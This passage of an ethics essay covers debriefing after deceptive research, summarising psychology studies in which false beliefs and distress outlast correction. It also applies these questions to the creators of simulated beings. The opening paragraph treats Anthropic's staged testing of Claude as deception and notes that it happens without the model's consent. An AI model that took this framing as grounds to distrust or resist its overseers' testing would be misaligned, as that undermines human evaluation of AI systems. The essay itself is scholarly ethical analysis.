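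Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, describes the character and values the company wants its Claude models to have. In it, Anthropic says that it cares about being honest with Claude but has to balance this against other considerations, such as testing Claude in artificial scenarios that would be dangerous or infeasible to run for real. It hopes at least to find ways for Claude to trust it when it counts. This disclosure resembles the general warning that psychologists give before authorized deception, since a model that has learned the text has been told that some of its situations may be staged, but not which ones. It doesn't amount to consent, because testing can begin without the model's agreement.

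The proposed review board would also adopt debriefing. As soon as doing so would no longer spoil the experiment, the researcher would tell the model that the situation was a test and that the bad events in it won't happen. This takes a sentence or two, but it may achieve very little, because the conversation often ends moments later, leaving hardly any time in which the instance could feel relieved.

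## What debriefing does for people who were deceived

Human subjects usually live for years after a debriefing, so psychologists can follow up to learn what it did for them. They have done this less often than one might expect, given how heavily they rely on debriefing to make deception acceptable.

In 2013 Roseanna Sommers and Franklin Miller, who had also worked on the placebo paper, set out four purposes of debriefing. *Honesty in Human Subject Research* quotes their list:

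- dehoaxing, which corrects false beliefs and gives people the truth they are owed;
- desensitizing, which deals with their distress;
- justifying the deception to them, so that the researcher has to answer for it;
- letting them withdraw their data, which restores some of the autonomy that the deception took away.

Relieving distress serves a person's welfare. Justifying the deception and offering to destroy the data are forms of respect, which the researcher owes even to subjects who leave happy. Correcting false beliefs can serve both welfare and respect. Oklahoma State University tells its researchers that dehoaxing is meant to prevent possible future harm, and it might, for example, stop a student from giving up nursing because she wrongly thinks she failed a test of empathy. But under Sommers and Miller's wording, the researcher owes her the truth even if the false belief would never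 have hurt her.

### Answering to the deceived person

Miller, Gluck and Wendler (2008), in *Debriefing and Accountability in Deceptive Research*, treat debriefing as a way to hold researchers accountable. They hold that deceiving someone is wrong unless something outweighs the wrong. A researcher who has deceived a subject should explain the deception and the reasons for it, apologize for infringing the principle of respect for persons, and offer to remove the subject's data. They also recommend ways to discuss the deception in scientific articles, which would make researchers accountable to their colleagues as well.

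The apology is the disputed part. In *Moral accountability and debriefing* (2008), a reply in the same issue of the journal, Benham argues that most researchers have no duty to apologize and no need to feel remorse. He sees debriefing as a chance to further define the relationship between researcher and participant. *Honesty in Human Subject Research* argues that someone who plans an act and the apology for it at the same time can't be very sorry and would evidently do it again.

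People can sincerely apologize for something they would do again. A woman who misses a friend's wedding because she is driving an injured stranger to hospital can be sorry she missed it and still think she chose correctly. A researcher who looked hard for an honest method and found none is in a similar position. The charge of insincerity is fairer against a laboratory that deceives people every week out of habit. Benham's view fits authorized deception best, since researchers have less to apologize for when the subject agreed to be misled.

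Accountability requires someone the subject can question. A subject who reads the explanation on a screen learns the researcher's reasons but can't dispute them. Many researchers don't give reasons to their colleagues either. In *Methodological and Inducement Manipulation*, O'Neil praises one team for being unusually open about withholding information and deceiving people, because too many others neither acknowledge such methods frankly nor defend them.

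### Whether a debriefing can supply missing consent

Some universities hope debriefing will do more than provide accountability. Radford University's *guidance on deception in research* lists "to repair the breach of informed consent" among the goals of debriefing. Under Northern Illinois University's *research deception guidelines*, the offer to withdraw data is supposed to compensate for the lack of prior consent by giving subjects control afterwards.

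*Honesty in Human Subject Research* argues that nothing a researcher does afterwards can replace asking for consent. Asking gives a person the chance to refuse. By the time of the debriefing, she can understand, forgive or put up with what happened, but she can no longer refuse it. Similarly, permission is the difference between borrowing someone's money and stealing it, and a thief who later asks for forgiveness still hasn't let the owner say no. Extra payment doesn't help either, and it may insult the subject by implying that her right to the truth could be bought.

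People can sometimes approve an act after it has happened. If an employee signs a contract without authority, the company can adopt it later. This approval means something because the company could instead have rejected the contract and usually avoided being bound by it. A deceived subject can't undo her participation by rejecting it afterwards. If she says she would have agreed anyway, this is good evidence that the deception didn't change her decision, and she may have little to complain about, but her statement still isn't consent.

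The offer to withdraw data does give her control over what the researcher may learn from her. In a memory experiment by Greenspan and Loftus, nine of the 389 students who completed both sessions withdrew their consent after the debriefing, and the researchers left their data out of the analysis.

### False beliefs that outlast a correction

Telling people the truth doesn't always change what they believe. In *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975) ran two experiments with a total of 60 high school students and 144 undergraduates, all female. Each participant tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones. The researchers then gave out scores they had fixed in advance, telling some participants that they had done well and others that they had done badly. Afterwards, they explained that the scores were random and didn't reflect performance.

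After this ordinary debriefing, participants' views of their own ability still leaned toward the false scores. In the second experiment, other people watched the participant do the task and overheard the debriefing, and their opinions of her ability also continued to reflect the score. Some participants received a longer "process" debriefing, which explained that first impressions often last after the evidence for them is gone. This generally removed participants' false beliefs about themselves.

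Ross and colleagues argue that the false beliefs persist because people explain their results to themselves. A woman who hears that she is good at the task may recall that friends bring her their troubles, and decide that this is why. After the researcher tells her the score was false, she still has the memory of her friends as a reason to think well of her judgment, though she would never have looked for that reason without the score.

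A standard debriefing tells people that their scores were false, but it may leave them thinking the test was real. McFarland and colleagues (2007) tried a debriefing that also told people the test itself was fake. *When a Negative Experience Sticks With You* describes this "revised" debriefing as more effective than the standard one at removing the effects of the false scores.

False memories can persist in the same way. In *What happens after debriefing?*, Greenspan and Loftus (2021) showed students a 45-second video of a theft in a park, then asked some of them questions containing false details, such as a red jacket when the woman's jacket was gray, or a stolen camera when the thief had taken a wallet. A research assistant read a debriefing aloud to some of the students, and all the students took another memory test online about a week later. The analysis covered 373 students, and some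 who had heard the debriefing still gave the false details.

In a second experiment, with 439 people and no experimenter in the room, Greenspan and Loftus tried a fuller debriefing that also explained how memory errors arise. The effect of the misinformation disappeared when the debriefing included a description of the specific false details. People also reported a better experience with the fuller version than with the usual one. The remedy seems easy to adopt, but researchers must know exactly which false beliefs they have caused.

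Greenspan and Loftus also review research on false memories of childhood. In one study by Otgaar and colleagues, a misleading interview led some people to remember a hot air balloon ride that never took place. After the debriefing, more than half of those people gave up the memory, and only one still both believed in the ride and remembered it. Another 38 percent no longer believed in the ride but still seemed to remember it. One of them accepted his father's word that there was no ride, then added, "But I really still have images of the balloon". In an earlier study with elementary school children, nearly 40 percent still insisted after the debriefing that they had choked on candy or been abducted by a UFO.

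The two studies suggest that a debriefing can fail in different ways. Dehoaxing failed for the children, who still held a false belief. The researcher had told the man with the balloon everything he was owed, and he believed it, but he still had a mental image that someone else had given him.

Debriefing is also difficult because the person correcting the belief has just admitted to lying. Greenspan and Loftus point out that a subject may suspect the debriefing is a set-up for another deception. They also describe a theory that people who are told a memory is false weigh the credibility of the correction against the strength of the memory. On that theory, an especially convincing deception requires an especially convincing correction, even though the subject now has good reason to distrust the researcher.

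### Distress that outlasts a correction

Correcting a false belief can relieve distress if the distress depends on that belief. A man who thinks he has electrocuted a stranger feels better when the stranger walks in unharmed. But bad feelings don't always depend on a false belief, and several experiments have found them hard to remove.

Miketta's doctoral thesis, *The Perseverance of Adverse Experimental Effects After Post-Experimental Debriefings and Interventions* (2018), reports five studies of threats to self-esteem, which she and Malte Friese published the following year. Compared with participants who received good feedback about themselves or none, those who received bad feedback felt worse and were quicker to see hostility in other people. Debriefing did not undo these effects, and a combined analysis of the five studies confirmed this. Some of the effects lasted a day or longer.

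In *When a Negative Experience Sticks With You*, Miketta and Friese later reported two experiments that tested the revised debriefing on people who had been made to feel excluded. Each student played a computer game in which three players throw a ball to one another. The computer controlled the other two players, who were supposedly at other German universities that in fact didn't exist. The game had 50 throws and lasted about four minutes. Included students got the ball a third of the time, while excluded students got it only twice, at the start.

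The debriefing told students all of this, including that chance had decided whether the others would exclude them. To continue, they had to confirm that they understood nobody had really left them out. Half of the students rated their mood before reading the debriefing and half afterwards, so the researchers could measure how much learning the truth affected mood. The first experiment had 85 students and the second had 92.

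Pooling the two, Miketta and Friese measured the gap between excluded and included players in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's ratings normally vary:

| Gap between excluded and included players | Before the debriefing | After the debriefing |
|---|---|---|
| Positive mood | 0.65 lower | 0.65 lower |
| Negative mood | 0.77 higher | 0.67 higher |

If moods follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.65 means that about 74 percent of the included players felt better than the average excluded player. If exclusion made no difference, the figure would be 50 percent. The debriefing may have helped a little, since excluded students who had read it reported slightly better moods than those who hadn't. But the experiments were too small to tell whether this difference was chance, or to rule out a fairly large benefit.

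The harm was also mild. In the second experiment, the excluded students who had read the debriefing rated their negative mood at 1.66 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.27 for the included ones. Exclusion had no measurable effect on self-esteem in either experiment.

The follow-up to the second experiment is more troubling because excluded students had thought about the experience more than included students and felt worse about it (2.03 out of 5, compared with 1.61). Fifty-two of the 92 students answered questions after leaving, half of them about eleven hours later or more. People who were still upset might have been more willing to answer, though excluded and included players dropped out at similar rates.

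Telling the students the truth may have helped so little because their distress didn't depend on believing in the other players. In earlier research, people seemed to feel about as bad when they knew from the start that a computer was ignoring them as when they thought other people were. Miketta and Friese suggest also addressing the feeling itself, for example by asking excluded students to write about times when other people liked and included them. They think researchers should treat a debriefing as a second experimental procedure that has to be at least as strong as the first.

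Miketta's thesis supports this with an experiment that deceived nobody, so there was no false belief to correct. Participants agreed to watch very unpleasant film clips that researchers use to produce mild symptoms of trauma. The symptoms fell sharply but hadn't completely disappeared by day 20.

Most researchers don't check for any of this. Miketta and Friese looked at 39 studies published in 2021 that used the ball game. Thirty-three either didn't mention a debriefing or gave no details of it, and none reported whether the debriefing had worked.

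### Whether deceived subjects mind

Other evidence suggests that these worries are exaggerated. Hertwig and Ortmann's *Deception in Experiments* sets out the case that Kimmel made in the 1990s. In several studies, deceived participants didn't regret taking part and thought the research useful. Some reported enjoying themselves more, being less bored and learning more than participants in honest experiments did. Students also objected to deception less than psychologists and ethics committees did. Larry Christensen's 1988 review concluded that research participants "do not seem to mind being misled".

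Greenspan and Loftus similarly found that students who were given false details and then debriefed said they learned more from the study than students who were given no false details. They also cite research in which people became less likely to fall for other fake news after taking part in a deceptive study of false memories and learning the truth. A good debriefing can apparently leave people better informed than they were before the study.

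Hertwig and Ortmann don't think this settles the matter. They note that Christensen's review left out his own earlier experiments, in which people who knew they had been manipulated tried to resist manipulation in later studies. In an experiment by Allen, only the deceived participants called the study worthless, were annoyed by it and wouldn't recommend it to a friend. Epstein and colleagues found that deception ranked second, after danger, among people's reasons for withdrawing from experiments.

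The findings conflict partly because "deception" covers many things, from a misleading title on a questionnaire to a faked emergency. Questions about regret can also miss what people felt. Finney repeated a well-known experiment in which actors give obviously wrong answers about the lengths of lines, to test whether the real participant will go along. The deceived participants were as willing as others to take part in future research and thought as highly of the study, but they became more depressed, hostile and anxious than the others.

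Hertwig and Ortmann also suggest that people who don't resent being deceived may be the ones who expected it. They conclude that the question is still undecided. Their review covers mostly older research, much of it from the 1960s and 1970s, but their criticism of how researchers measured resentment doesn't depend on the age of the studies.

If nearly every deceived subject were content, researchers could worry less about distress, but they would still owe every subject an explanation. *Honesty in Human Subject Research* gives the example of someone with so little self-respect that she thinks she has no rights. A researcher can wrong her even though she won't feel wronged by anything he does.

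### When researchers may leave out the debriefing

The psychologists' code requires researchers to explain a deception, but the Common Rule calls for additional information afterwards only "whenever appropriate", a phrase the review board has to interpret. *Deceiving Without Debriefing* (2013) says that American regulations permit deception with or without a debriefing, as long as the deception is necessary and justified and the study meets the other requirements.

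Sommers and Miller would allow researchers to omit debriefing much less often. The researcher must have no practical way to debrief people, the deception must be harmless, and the study must be one that any reasonable person would be content to have taken part in. For example, a researcher who drops stamped letters in the street to see how many strangers will post them doesn't need to debrief the strangers. She can't find them afterwards, the deception does them no harm, and hardly anyone would mind having posted a letter.

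Researchers and boards more often justify withholding the truth by the harm it would do. Centenary's *debriefing guidelines* give the example of a student whom researchers chose because other students had voted her unattractive. Telling her this seems cruel. Athabasca University's *Principle H* quotes an older version of the psychologists' code, from 1982, under which a researcher who withholds the truth for humane reasons has a special responsibility to watch for harm to the participant.

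If the truth would hurt the subjects, that is at least as much a reason not to run the study as a reason not to debrief them. The researcher knew how she would choose her subjects before she recruited anyone, so she could have foreseen that each of them would end up either hurt or permanently misled. The more the truth would hurt, the less likely the study is to meet Sommers and Miller's other conditions, because a deception that would devastate someone who learned of it is hardly innocuous, and a reasonable person might well object to it.

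The researcher is also a poor judge of how much the truth would hurt, because she would rather not have the conversation. Centenary requires her to justify the omission in writing and leaves the decision to the board. Silence also does harm that the person who stays silent doesn't see, and many of Milgram's participants lived with that harm for almost a year.

Impracticability is a better reason not to debrief when it is true, because nobody can have a duty to explain things to people she can't find. But researchers often create the difficulty themselves. *On the (Mis)Use of Deception in Web-Based Research* describes how online studies lose people who close the browser early. A researcher who collected email addresses at the start could still write to them. If she doesn't want to hold addresses, she could publish an explanation where participants are likely to see it. These measures won't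 reach everyone, but a board should ask about them before it accepts that a debriefing is impossible.

Researchers also say that some deceptions are too trivial to mention. *Honesty in Human Subject Research* argues that people can have a right to the truth even about matters that make no practical difference to them. A woman who has no plans for her savings is still entitled not to be lied to about her bank balance. Explaining a trivial deception also takes only a minute and upsets nobody. Triviality can excuse a researcher who is unable to reach her subjects, but not one who is still in the room with them.

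A more self-interested reason is that subjects who have heard about one deception may be suspicious in the next experiment, which can distort results. Hertwig and Ortmann found fourteen studies of conformity that compared suspicious participants with unsuspicious ones, and in ten of them the suspicious participants conformed less.

They also describe a mock jury study in which one of the six jurors had a real epileptic seizure. Three of the other five wondered whether it was genuine, and two looked around for hidden observers while helping him. The suspicion seems to have come mainly from psychology courses, so leaving out debriefings would not have prevented it. A researcher who needs unsuspecting subjects can also delay the explanation until she has finished collecting data. In a study Athabasca describes, children met a supposed stranger one at a time, and the researchers didn't explain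 until the whole class had finished, about two hours later, partly so that the children wouldn't warn each other.

### How long the deceptions lasted

The deceptions in the debriefing experiments were short. The video of the theft ran for 45 seconds, and the memory test with the false details followed within about ten minutes. The ball game took four minutes of a twenty-minute session. Yet some students gave the false details a week later. Half of the people who answered the follow-up about the ball game did so after about eleven hours or more.

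None of these experiments compared a short deception with a long one, so it would be a mistake to predict from them that a deception of one year would need 160 years to wear off. People might recover from both at much the same rate, or they might even get used to a long deception and mind it less.

Still, research on why corrections fail suggests that longer deceptions will be harder to correct. If false beliefs survive because people find their own reasons for them, someone who has held one for a year has had more time to find reasons and has probably made decisions based on it. The debriefing that worked best in the memory experiments named each false detail. A researcher can do that for a jacket and a stolen camera, but after a year of deception she may not know everything her subject has inferred from what she told him.

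The participants also had plenty of true information to weigh against the false information. A student who believes for twenty minutes that she is bad at understanding people has years of friendships as evidence against it, and she goes back to those friends the same afternoon. Even with that help, an ordinary debriefing didn't fully restore the participants' opinions of themselves.

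## What is owed when the simulation ends

When a session ends, a psychologist knows which participant she has deceived, and that participant goes home to a life they remember. The creator of a simulation can't count on knowing whom they deceived or on that person having a remembered life to return to. In variant A the inhabitant becomes Mara again, but in variant B the woman who wakes has never heard of Mara. In variants C and D the inhabitant may have no home outside the simulation.

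The four purposes of debriefing still apply, but what the creator must do to achieve them depends on the variant.

| | Correct false beliefs | Relieve distress | Justify the deception | Give control over the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A:** Mara regains her memories | Her memories supply much of the truth, but not which companions were conscious. | She may grieve for people who never felt anything. | The creator answers to someone who remembers agreeing. | Mara decides. |
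| **B:** her memories are gone | She has to take forty years of her past on trust. | She loses her world and arrives among strangers who know her. | The creator can only explain why Mara agreed. | The woman who wakes decides. |
| **C:** a copy went in | The copy also learns that Mara was at home throughout. | She can't simply go back to Mara's house. | The creator and Mara both have to answer to the copy. | The copy decides. |
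| **D:** the inhabitant is a new mind | She learns that she had no life before the simulation. | She has no earlier home to return to. | The creator has no agreement to cite. | The inhabitant decides. |

In variant C, the creator owes the explanation to the copy, who held the false belief for thirty years. The creator might debrief only Mara, because she signed the form and is easy to reach, but nobody deceived her. Mara can hear how the life went if the copy wants to tell her.

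### Mara's return

In variant A, the creator should explain the simulation to Mara before restoring her old memories, and ask whether she wants them back. Restoring them first would be easier, because she would then remember agreeing. But she would never hear the explanation as the person she has been for thirty years, and the creator would never have to face that person's objections.

Most people would probably accept, since they would gain forty years of memories and lose none they now have. Putting those memories into a competent adult's mind is still a large intervention that ordinarily needs her consent, even though her refusal would mean that Mara's family loses Mara, which is a serious loss. The creator should have warned Mara beforehand that it would ask.

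If Mara accepts, she wakes on the third day with seventy years of memories in a forty-year-old body. She remembers her month of questions and the consent statement, so she already knows much of what a debriefing would tell her. The creator could have altered those memories, but she can check what she remembers of the statement against a signed copy if she left one with a friend.

Mara can't tell from her memories which of her companions were conscious. If the creator has found out, it should tell her and say how sure it is. Participants in laboratory experiments are often relieved to learn that nobody was really hurt. Mara, however, would learn that her husband of twenty years never loved her, if he had no experiences. But she may be comforted to learn that a friend who seemed to die slowly and in pain felt nothing.

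The creator shouldn't tell her that she has no reason to grieve because her husband never had any experiences. In *Real Virtuality*, a proposed code of ethics for virtual reality, Madary and Metzinger (2016) report that a virtual world feels more real when more of its characters recognize and respond to the user. They expect this to hold even if the social contact is an illusion. A long marriage would provide a great deal of such recognition, and its effects won't disappear when she learns the truth.

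If her daughter was conscious, Mara will want to know where she is. Like the inhabitant in variant D, the daughter began her life inside the simulation, so the creator owes her an explanation of her own.

Even short periods in virtual reality can affect people afterwards. Madary and Metzinger describe an experiment in which people who had inhabited an aged version of themselves later set aside more money for retirement. In another, people who had flown through a virtual city like Superman were more likely to help pick up spilled pens than people who had flown through it in a helicopter. At the time, researchers had typically immersed people for minutes, not hours, so we can't use these results to predict the effects of thirty years in a simulation. But thirty years of ordinary life change people a great deal, and thirty years of a simulated life that feels ordinary presumably would too.

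Madary and Metzinger also suspect that heavy use of virtual reality could trigger depersonalization/derealization disorder, in which people feel that they or their surroundings are unreal without believing it. Mara might feel this way and also have reason to believe it. A headset user knows that the pit in front of her is virtual, whereas Mara was wrong about her whole world for thirty years. Now the creator that deceived her says that this world is real. A password she chose beforehand wouldn't prove it, because a creator with access to her memories could know the password. The creator should admit that it can't prove its claim, and make sure she doesn't have to rely on its word in practical matters.

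Mara will need help for much longer than someone taking off a headset. For her, thirty years have passed since she last did her job, but her sister saw her on Friday and expects the same woman on Monday. Zawadzki (2023), in *The Ethics of Memory Modification*, argues that changing people's memories without considering their relationships may leave them unable to construct and maintain their own identities. Mara has such relationships in both worlds. The creator should prepare her family before she comes home, and nobody should treat her attachment to her simulated family as a symptom to cure.

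### A report about a stranger

In variant B the creator has no memories to restore. It tells the woman who wakes that she used to be Mara, that she lived for forty years before the simulation and that she chose to forget those years. She may believe this as she would believe a well-documented biography, but to her it is about a stranger. Nothing she remembers confirms it, and like the man who kept his images of the balloon, she would still have images of a whole invented childhood, which seem as vivid as ever.

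Films of Mara questioning the creator could persuade her that someone who looked like her agreed. The creator shouldn't present them as a reminder, because she has no memory of agreeing. A message Mara recorded for her might help more, if Mara explained her reasons and didn't give orders.

Not telling someone about the simulation wouldn't keep it hidden for long. In *Should We Be Erasing Memories?*, Liao, Sandberg and Savulescu point out that someone who erased the memory of a personal tragedy would probably still learn of it, since family and friends would have evidence that it happened. They imagine a soldier who forgets what he did in a war. He may hold false beliefs about his courage or cruelty, and evidence he later finds may conflict with the identity he has since created.

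The woman in variant B will meet such evidence as soon as someone calls her Mara and expects her to know them. The creator should therefore explain her situation before she sees anyone, including practical matters such as Mara's illnesses, debts, marriage and children. She may want to take up some of that life, but she shouldn't have to resume a marriage to a man she has never met.

The copy in variant C has the opposite difficulty if the creator restores her memories, because she remembers a house and a family that the woman she was copied from never left. The being in variant D has no old life to remember or miss. Telling either of them the truth is of little use unless the creator also gives them somewhere to live.

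### Erasing the simulated life afterwards

The creator could avoid most of this in variant A by deleting Mara's memories of the thirty simulated years when it restores her earlier ones. She would wake knowing that she had agreed to a simulated life but remembering none of it, so she would have no false beliefs to correct and nobody to grieve for.

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) describes a patient who must have very painful surgery without an anesthetic and is then given a drug that makes him forget it. He wakes up unsure whether he has had the operation. A nurse tells him that either he suffered for ten hours yesterday or he will suffer for one hour later today. Parfit would prefer to have had the ten hours, and thinks most people would agree. In a second version, the patient remembers yesterday's pain but not how long it lasted. Parfit would still rather have had five hours of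 pain with none to come than have had two hours and face another hour.

Parfit doesn't conclude from this that forgotten suffering hardly matters. A patient who expects an hour of pain today has reason to dread it even though he will forget it. Someone about to die has reason to be concerned if he learns that his death will be painful, though he will never remember it. The example shows that people are relieved when suffering is behind them. Mara would feel that relief even if the creator had treated her badly, so it wouldn't show that she approved.

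Parfit also mentions writers who think that "a double dose of amnesia is as good as an anaesthetic". On this view, a person needn't be concerned about future suffering if she will remember nothing else during it and nothing of it afterwards. Parfit calls the view controversial and says it doesn't apply to his patient, who keeps his memories during the operation. It does apply to Mara if the creator deletes her memories of the simulated years.

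The double-dose claim only covers what Mara can rationally ignore before she goes in, and the inhabitant can't ignore a funeral in year twelve. If Mara may disregard those years because no memory connects them to her, they begin to look like someone else's, and the creator owes that person an explanation before it deletes everything she remembers. If the years are Mara's own, she has a strong claim to be told what happened in them.

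The inhabitant would also lose far more than the patient, who forgets only a few hours. The deletion would take every day she can remember, along with her plans and attachments, and for her this would be close to death.

Doctors already use drugs that prevent patients from remembering unpleasant procedures. According to *Ethics of Amnestics and Analgesics* (Salis and Brenna, 2022), conscious sedation can prevent memory but often doesn't fully relieve pain. The paper distinguishes the experience of pain, which painkillers treat, from the memory of it, which amnesia-inducing drugs treat, and argues that each can cause harm. On this account, deleting Mara's memory of the simulated years could spare her some lasting harm, but it couldn't reduce what she suffered at the time.

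After sedation, patients also normally know that the procedure took place and can ask about it. The closer comparison is with patients who wake unexpectedly during surgery. In *Why philosophy is important to medical ethics*, Savulescu connects these patients with Parfit's example. Some can feel pain and fear but can't move or speak. An anesthetist who notices can give a drug that makes them forget. The bioethicist Walter Glannon thinks this might be justified even without consent. MJA InSight+ (2014), reporting his view, raises the concern that the practice could be abused, since the forgotten event could be an insult or a criminal assault.

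A woman who was awake during a biopsy heard a comment that a tissue sample was cancerous and became very upset. The anesthetist immediately gave her propofol, and afterwards she couldn't recall the episode. This may have been kind, but it also left her unable to complain. A creator that deletes thirty years of its subject's memories has a stronger motive than the anesthetist to hide something, because it planned the deception and would be deleting the subject's evidence. Herbert, in *From Lab to Court*, describes certain findings about memory as a recipe for committing an atrocity and leaving the victim unable to identify the interrogator.

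Mara would still know that the creator had deceived her, because she remembers agreeing to be deceived, but she couldn't know from memory whether the creator had kept its promises. If the inhabitant's distress crossed a stopping threshold in year twelve and the creator ignored it, Mara could find out only if someone else had kept a record. Deleting the memories before explaining anything therefore leaves the duty to explain unfulfilled and makes that failure harder to detect.

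Mara might want to forget once she has heard the explanation. Liao and Sandberg (2008), in *The normativity of memory modification*, would let individuals make such decisions, as long as they have no duty to keep the memories and don't harm others, or themselves in certain ways. That is a good reason to let Mara choose, but not to let the creator choose for her. The creator also can't presume that she would want to forget. Herbert reports that when Elizabeth Loftus and her students asked people about a drug that removes painful memories, the vast majority didn't want it.

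Mara might also have reasons to keep her memories for other people's sake. Liao and colleagues suggest that a Holocaust victim's memories may be so important as evidence that there is a duty to keep them, unless they are very traumatic. Mara may be the only person outside the simulation who knew the conscious people in it. Liao and colleagues also imagine someone who is treated to soften the memory of being hit by a drunk driver, and ask whether he would forgive the driver too easily. If Mara forgave the creator after forgetting what it had put her through, her forgiveness would mean very little.

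If she still wants to forget, the creator should suppress the memories in a way that lets her recover them later, and an independent body should keep the records. Her wishes before she entered aren't enough, because after living those thirty years she may not want to forget them.

### Switching off the inhabitant

In variants C and D, the creator can avoid the debriefing by switching off the simulation with the inhabitant still in it. It might then claim that its silence wrongs nobody, because nobody is left to want the truth. Some characters in Iain M. Banks's science fiction novel *The Hydrogen Sonata* reason similarly about simulated populations. They argue that nobody suffers if the end is instant and comes without warning, and that the beings didn't exist before the simulation and don't exist after it.

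The creator's duty to explain begins before the simulation ends. Shutting the simulation down doesn't cancel that duty, just as a man who owes money on Friday can't clear the debt by killing his creditor on Thursday. The creator controls the date of the shutdown, so there is always a last day on which it could tell the inhabitant. If it deliberately lets that day pass, it wrongs her while she is still alive. But if it had good reason to wait until year thirty to tell her, and a power failure ended the simulation in year nine, its fault would be that it hadn't protected her from power failures.

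A creator that doesn't tell a simulated being about the shutdown does spare her the fear of it. In *Can't Unbirth a Child* (2008), Yudkowsky warned against creating conscious beings, because nobody can undo their creation. A commenter asked whether it would be wrong to run an emulation for one happy day and shut it down after it went to bed, since a happy day is surely better than never existing. That argument could at most justify creating the emulation, not shutting it down, because by bedtime the emulation already exists.

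Telling her an hour before the end would let her ask questions and say goodbye, but it might be the worst hour of her life. In variant A, learning the truth removes her fear of death because she is going to wake, but here she would learn that she is about to die. If the shutdown is unavoidable, perhaps because the hardware is failing, she should be told early enough to decide how to spend the time she has left.

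Usually, though, the creator could keep her running. At 3,650 times normal speed, another fifty years would take:

50 × 365 ÷ 3,650 = 5 days

If the creator couldn't pay for five days at full speed, it could run her more slowly for several months, and she wouldn't notice. It could also pause her until it found the money, though a pause that nobody intends to end is no better than a shutdown. The creator would still owe her the truth, because keeping her alive without telling her would only prolong the deception.

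Several writers support a duty of this kind. Yudkowsky argued that every conscious being has a right to exist for its own purposes and that nobody may force it to stay in a simulation. He was replying to Lee Corbin, who had argued in 2001 that shutting down a simulation of conscious beings is acceptable as long as nobody is cruel. Schwitzgebel and Garza, in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, compare the creator's obligations to those of a parent to a child. In Banks's novel, most people either avoid creating simulated populations or create only those they are prepared to run indefinitely.

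The comparison with parents supports a more limited duty than running a simulation forever. Parents must look after a child until she can look after herself, and they may not kill her, but they don't have to guarantee that she never dies. An inhabitant can't look after herself while the creator owns the computer she runs on, so the creator's duty should last at least until she has secure access to hardware and some way to pay for it. A creator that plans to simulate a million conscious people should find the money for this before starting the simulation.

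### When to explain, and whom else to tell

The psychologists' rule of explaining "as early as is feasible" is harder to apply to a simulated life. In an hour's experiment, participation and data collection end at almost the same time, but in a simulation they can end decades apart. An inhabitant who participates until she dies won't be there to hear an explanation at the end. If children keep being born in the simulation, data collection may never end.

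The deadline for debriefing should depend on each inhabitant's circumstances. If she agreed to the deception before entering, the creator should explain it by the date in the agreement, or sooner if the deception stops serving the purpose she agreed to. For example, if the creator has learned what it wanted to know by year eight, it should tell her then. If she never agreed, the creator should tell her as soon as she can understand the explanation, and any delay needs a justification that doesn't depend on her consent.

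The creator must slow the simulation before anyone outside starts talking to the being inside, or she will wait months for each answer. The explanation will take many conversations, because she may have built thirty years of beliefs on false details.

An inhabitant who is content might prefer not to know that her world is a simulation, just as some patients prefer not to hear a prognosis. But she can't decline information she doesn't know exists. The creator could ask everyone in the simulation, as part of a routine survey, whether they would want to know a disturbing truth that they could do nothing about. Their answers wouldn't settle the matter, because an inhabitant might be able to leave the simulation, and might want to know for that reason.

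To make a fairer offer, the creator would tell her that there is an important fact about her situation, that it might upset her, and that knowing it would give her a choice she doesn't now have. Even this reveals a good deal. If she refuses, the creator should respect that and let her ask again whenever she likes. It then doesn't have to tell her the fact, but it still has to explain its conduct to someone else, such as an independent guardian.

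Telling one inhabitant also affects the others. Suppose Mara's daughter is conscious, and Mara leaves after thirty years. If nobody tells the daughter, she will think her mother has died or abandoned her. The creator would have to stage a death or a disappearance, newly deceiving someone who had agreed to nothing. Before Mara leaves, the creator should tell the people who would mourn her the truth, or at least offer to.

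Inhabitants who learn the truth might tell others, which a researcher would want to prevent. But waiting until everyone has finished, as researchers once did with a class of children, could keep the first inhabitant of a large simulation waiting for the rest of her life. The creator could avoid this by telling everyone together, or by making a place outside the simulation where those who know the truth can live and receive visitors. If neither is possible, the creator should give more weight to the interests of people who never agreed to take part than to cleaner data.

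### What the creator owes besides the truth

The creator should apologize for deceiving the inhabitant. In variant A a modest apology may be enough, since Mara accepted the plan, but in variant D the creator doesn't have that excuse. The creator doesn't have to apologize for every sorrow, though. University of Essex's *We might one day create virtual worlds with characters* (2022) argues that characters with free will must be able to suffer, because they couldn't develop morals if nothing bad ever happened. If that is right, it may excuse creating a world that includes grief, but not the deception, because people can have free will and still know they are in a simulation.

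The inhabitant should also control the recordings of her life. Madary and Metzinger warn that body movements captured in virtual reality may be distinctive enough to identify a person. They suggest continuously reminding users that researchers are recording them, perhaps with a small symbol in the display. A symbol that stayed in the inhabitant's view for thirty years would make her suspicious, so the creator can't get her continuing consent this way. The creator should instead keep the recordings sealed until she can decide what happens to them.

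When a simulation ends, a person who lived in it may want the creator to destroy its recordings of her, but they may also contain the only pictures of her daughter. She should be able to keep a private copy and still forbid the creator to use its copy. Other conscious people who appear in the recordings need a say too.

Savulescu asks whether patients who wake during surgery should receive compensation for pain they can't remember. If the suffering was bad for them when it happened, they are still owed compensation after forgetting it, and so is an inhabitant whose memories the creator deletes. The creator should base the amount on the time she lived through rather than the time that passed outside. If she lived thirty years in a simulation that ran for three days, a rate of $100 a day would give her about $1.1 million instead of $300.

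Money is useful to Mara, who has a house and a bank account, but the inhabitant in variant D may need computing time, a body or legal standing before she can spend any. Compensation in any form shouldn't depend on her forgiving the creator or keeping quiet.

The creator should also offer her the choice to return, if the simulated world can continue. Yudkowsky's subjunctive condition concerned what an inhabitant would choose if she knew the truth. This woman now knows it, so the creator can ask her. Before she answers, she should have time to recover from the news, an adviser who doesn't work for the creator, and the option of a tolerable life outside. She should also hear what will happen to her companions either way.

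She might go back with her memories intact. The creator would then no longer be deceiving her, though it might still be deceiving her neighbors. Or she might ask to forget again. Because she has already lived there without knowing what it was, she would know more about what she was agreeing to than Mara did. But her agreement wouldn't commit her to staying another thirty years, so she would still need ways to leave. It also wouldn't count as consent to the years she has already lived there, and homesickness might be much of the reason she agreed.

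If Mara refuses to return, the creator should tell future entrants. Suppose a hundred inhabitants learn the truth and forty decide not to go back. The next person to receive the same offer should know this before she signs. She should also know that the creator asked these inhabitants only at the end, long after their grief in year twelve.
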